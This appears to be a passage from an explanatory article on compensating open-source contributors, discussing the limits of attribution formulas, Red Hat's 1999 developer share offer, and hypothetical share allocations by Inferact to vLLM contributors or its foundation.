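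Under all three rules, some important contributors would also get little or nothing. The reviewer gets little, although she may have prevented a disaster that never shows up in the figures. A researcher who proves that five ideas don't work saves others from trying them, but none of that work appears in the final model. The engine also relies on other people's software. Jerphanion told Osborne that OpenBLAS, a mathematical library on which many projects depend, had only two maintainers and was invisible to the public. A formula that counts only work inside one project would pay those maintainers nothing.

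For these reasons, it usually makes more sense to spend the $1 million on future work. The project could hire the reviewer and the memory specialist, and give some money to the maintainers of OpenBLAS. People would still disagree about whom to hire, but nobody would have to put a price on every past change.

### Shares for people who have already done the work

A company can reward past contributors approximately, without an exact formula. Probabl has 14 co-founders, and Varoquaux says two-thirds of them are scikit-learn contributors. That spreads ownership more widely than in most start-ups, but scikit-learn had 2,752 contributors by late 2023, so nearly all of them are outside the group.

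Red Hat tried to reach more people when it first sold shares to the public in August 1999. It invited thousands of open-source developers to buy shares at $14, the price set before trading began, and the shares closed at about $52 on the first day. A developer who bought 100 shares for $1,400 had a paper profit of about $3,800 by the end of that day. But developers needed the money up front, and the broker turned some away because they had too little investing experience.

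Giving the shares away would avoid that problem but create others. If Inferact had set aside shares worth 1% of its $800 million valuation for vLLM's 2,000 contributors, each would have received about $4,000 on paper. Many couldn't have sold their shares for years, some might have owed tax immediately, and the company would have had to deal with shareholders in dozens of countries.

Inferact could instead give the same 1% to the foundation that hosts vLLM. The foundation could spend the $8 million on testing hardware, independent maintainers, or grants to people whose past work a panel considers important. Individual contributors would get less money, but the project would depend less on Inferact. The foundation would have to wait for a chance to sell the shares, and they would be worth nothing if Inferact failed first.
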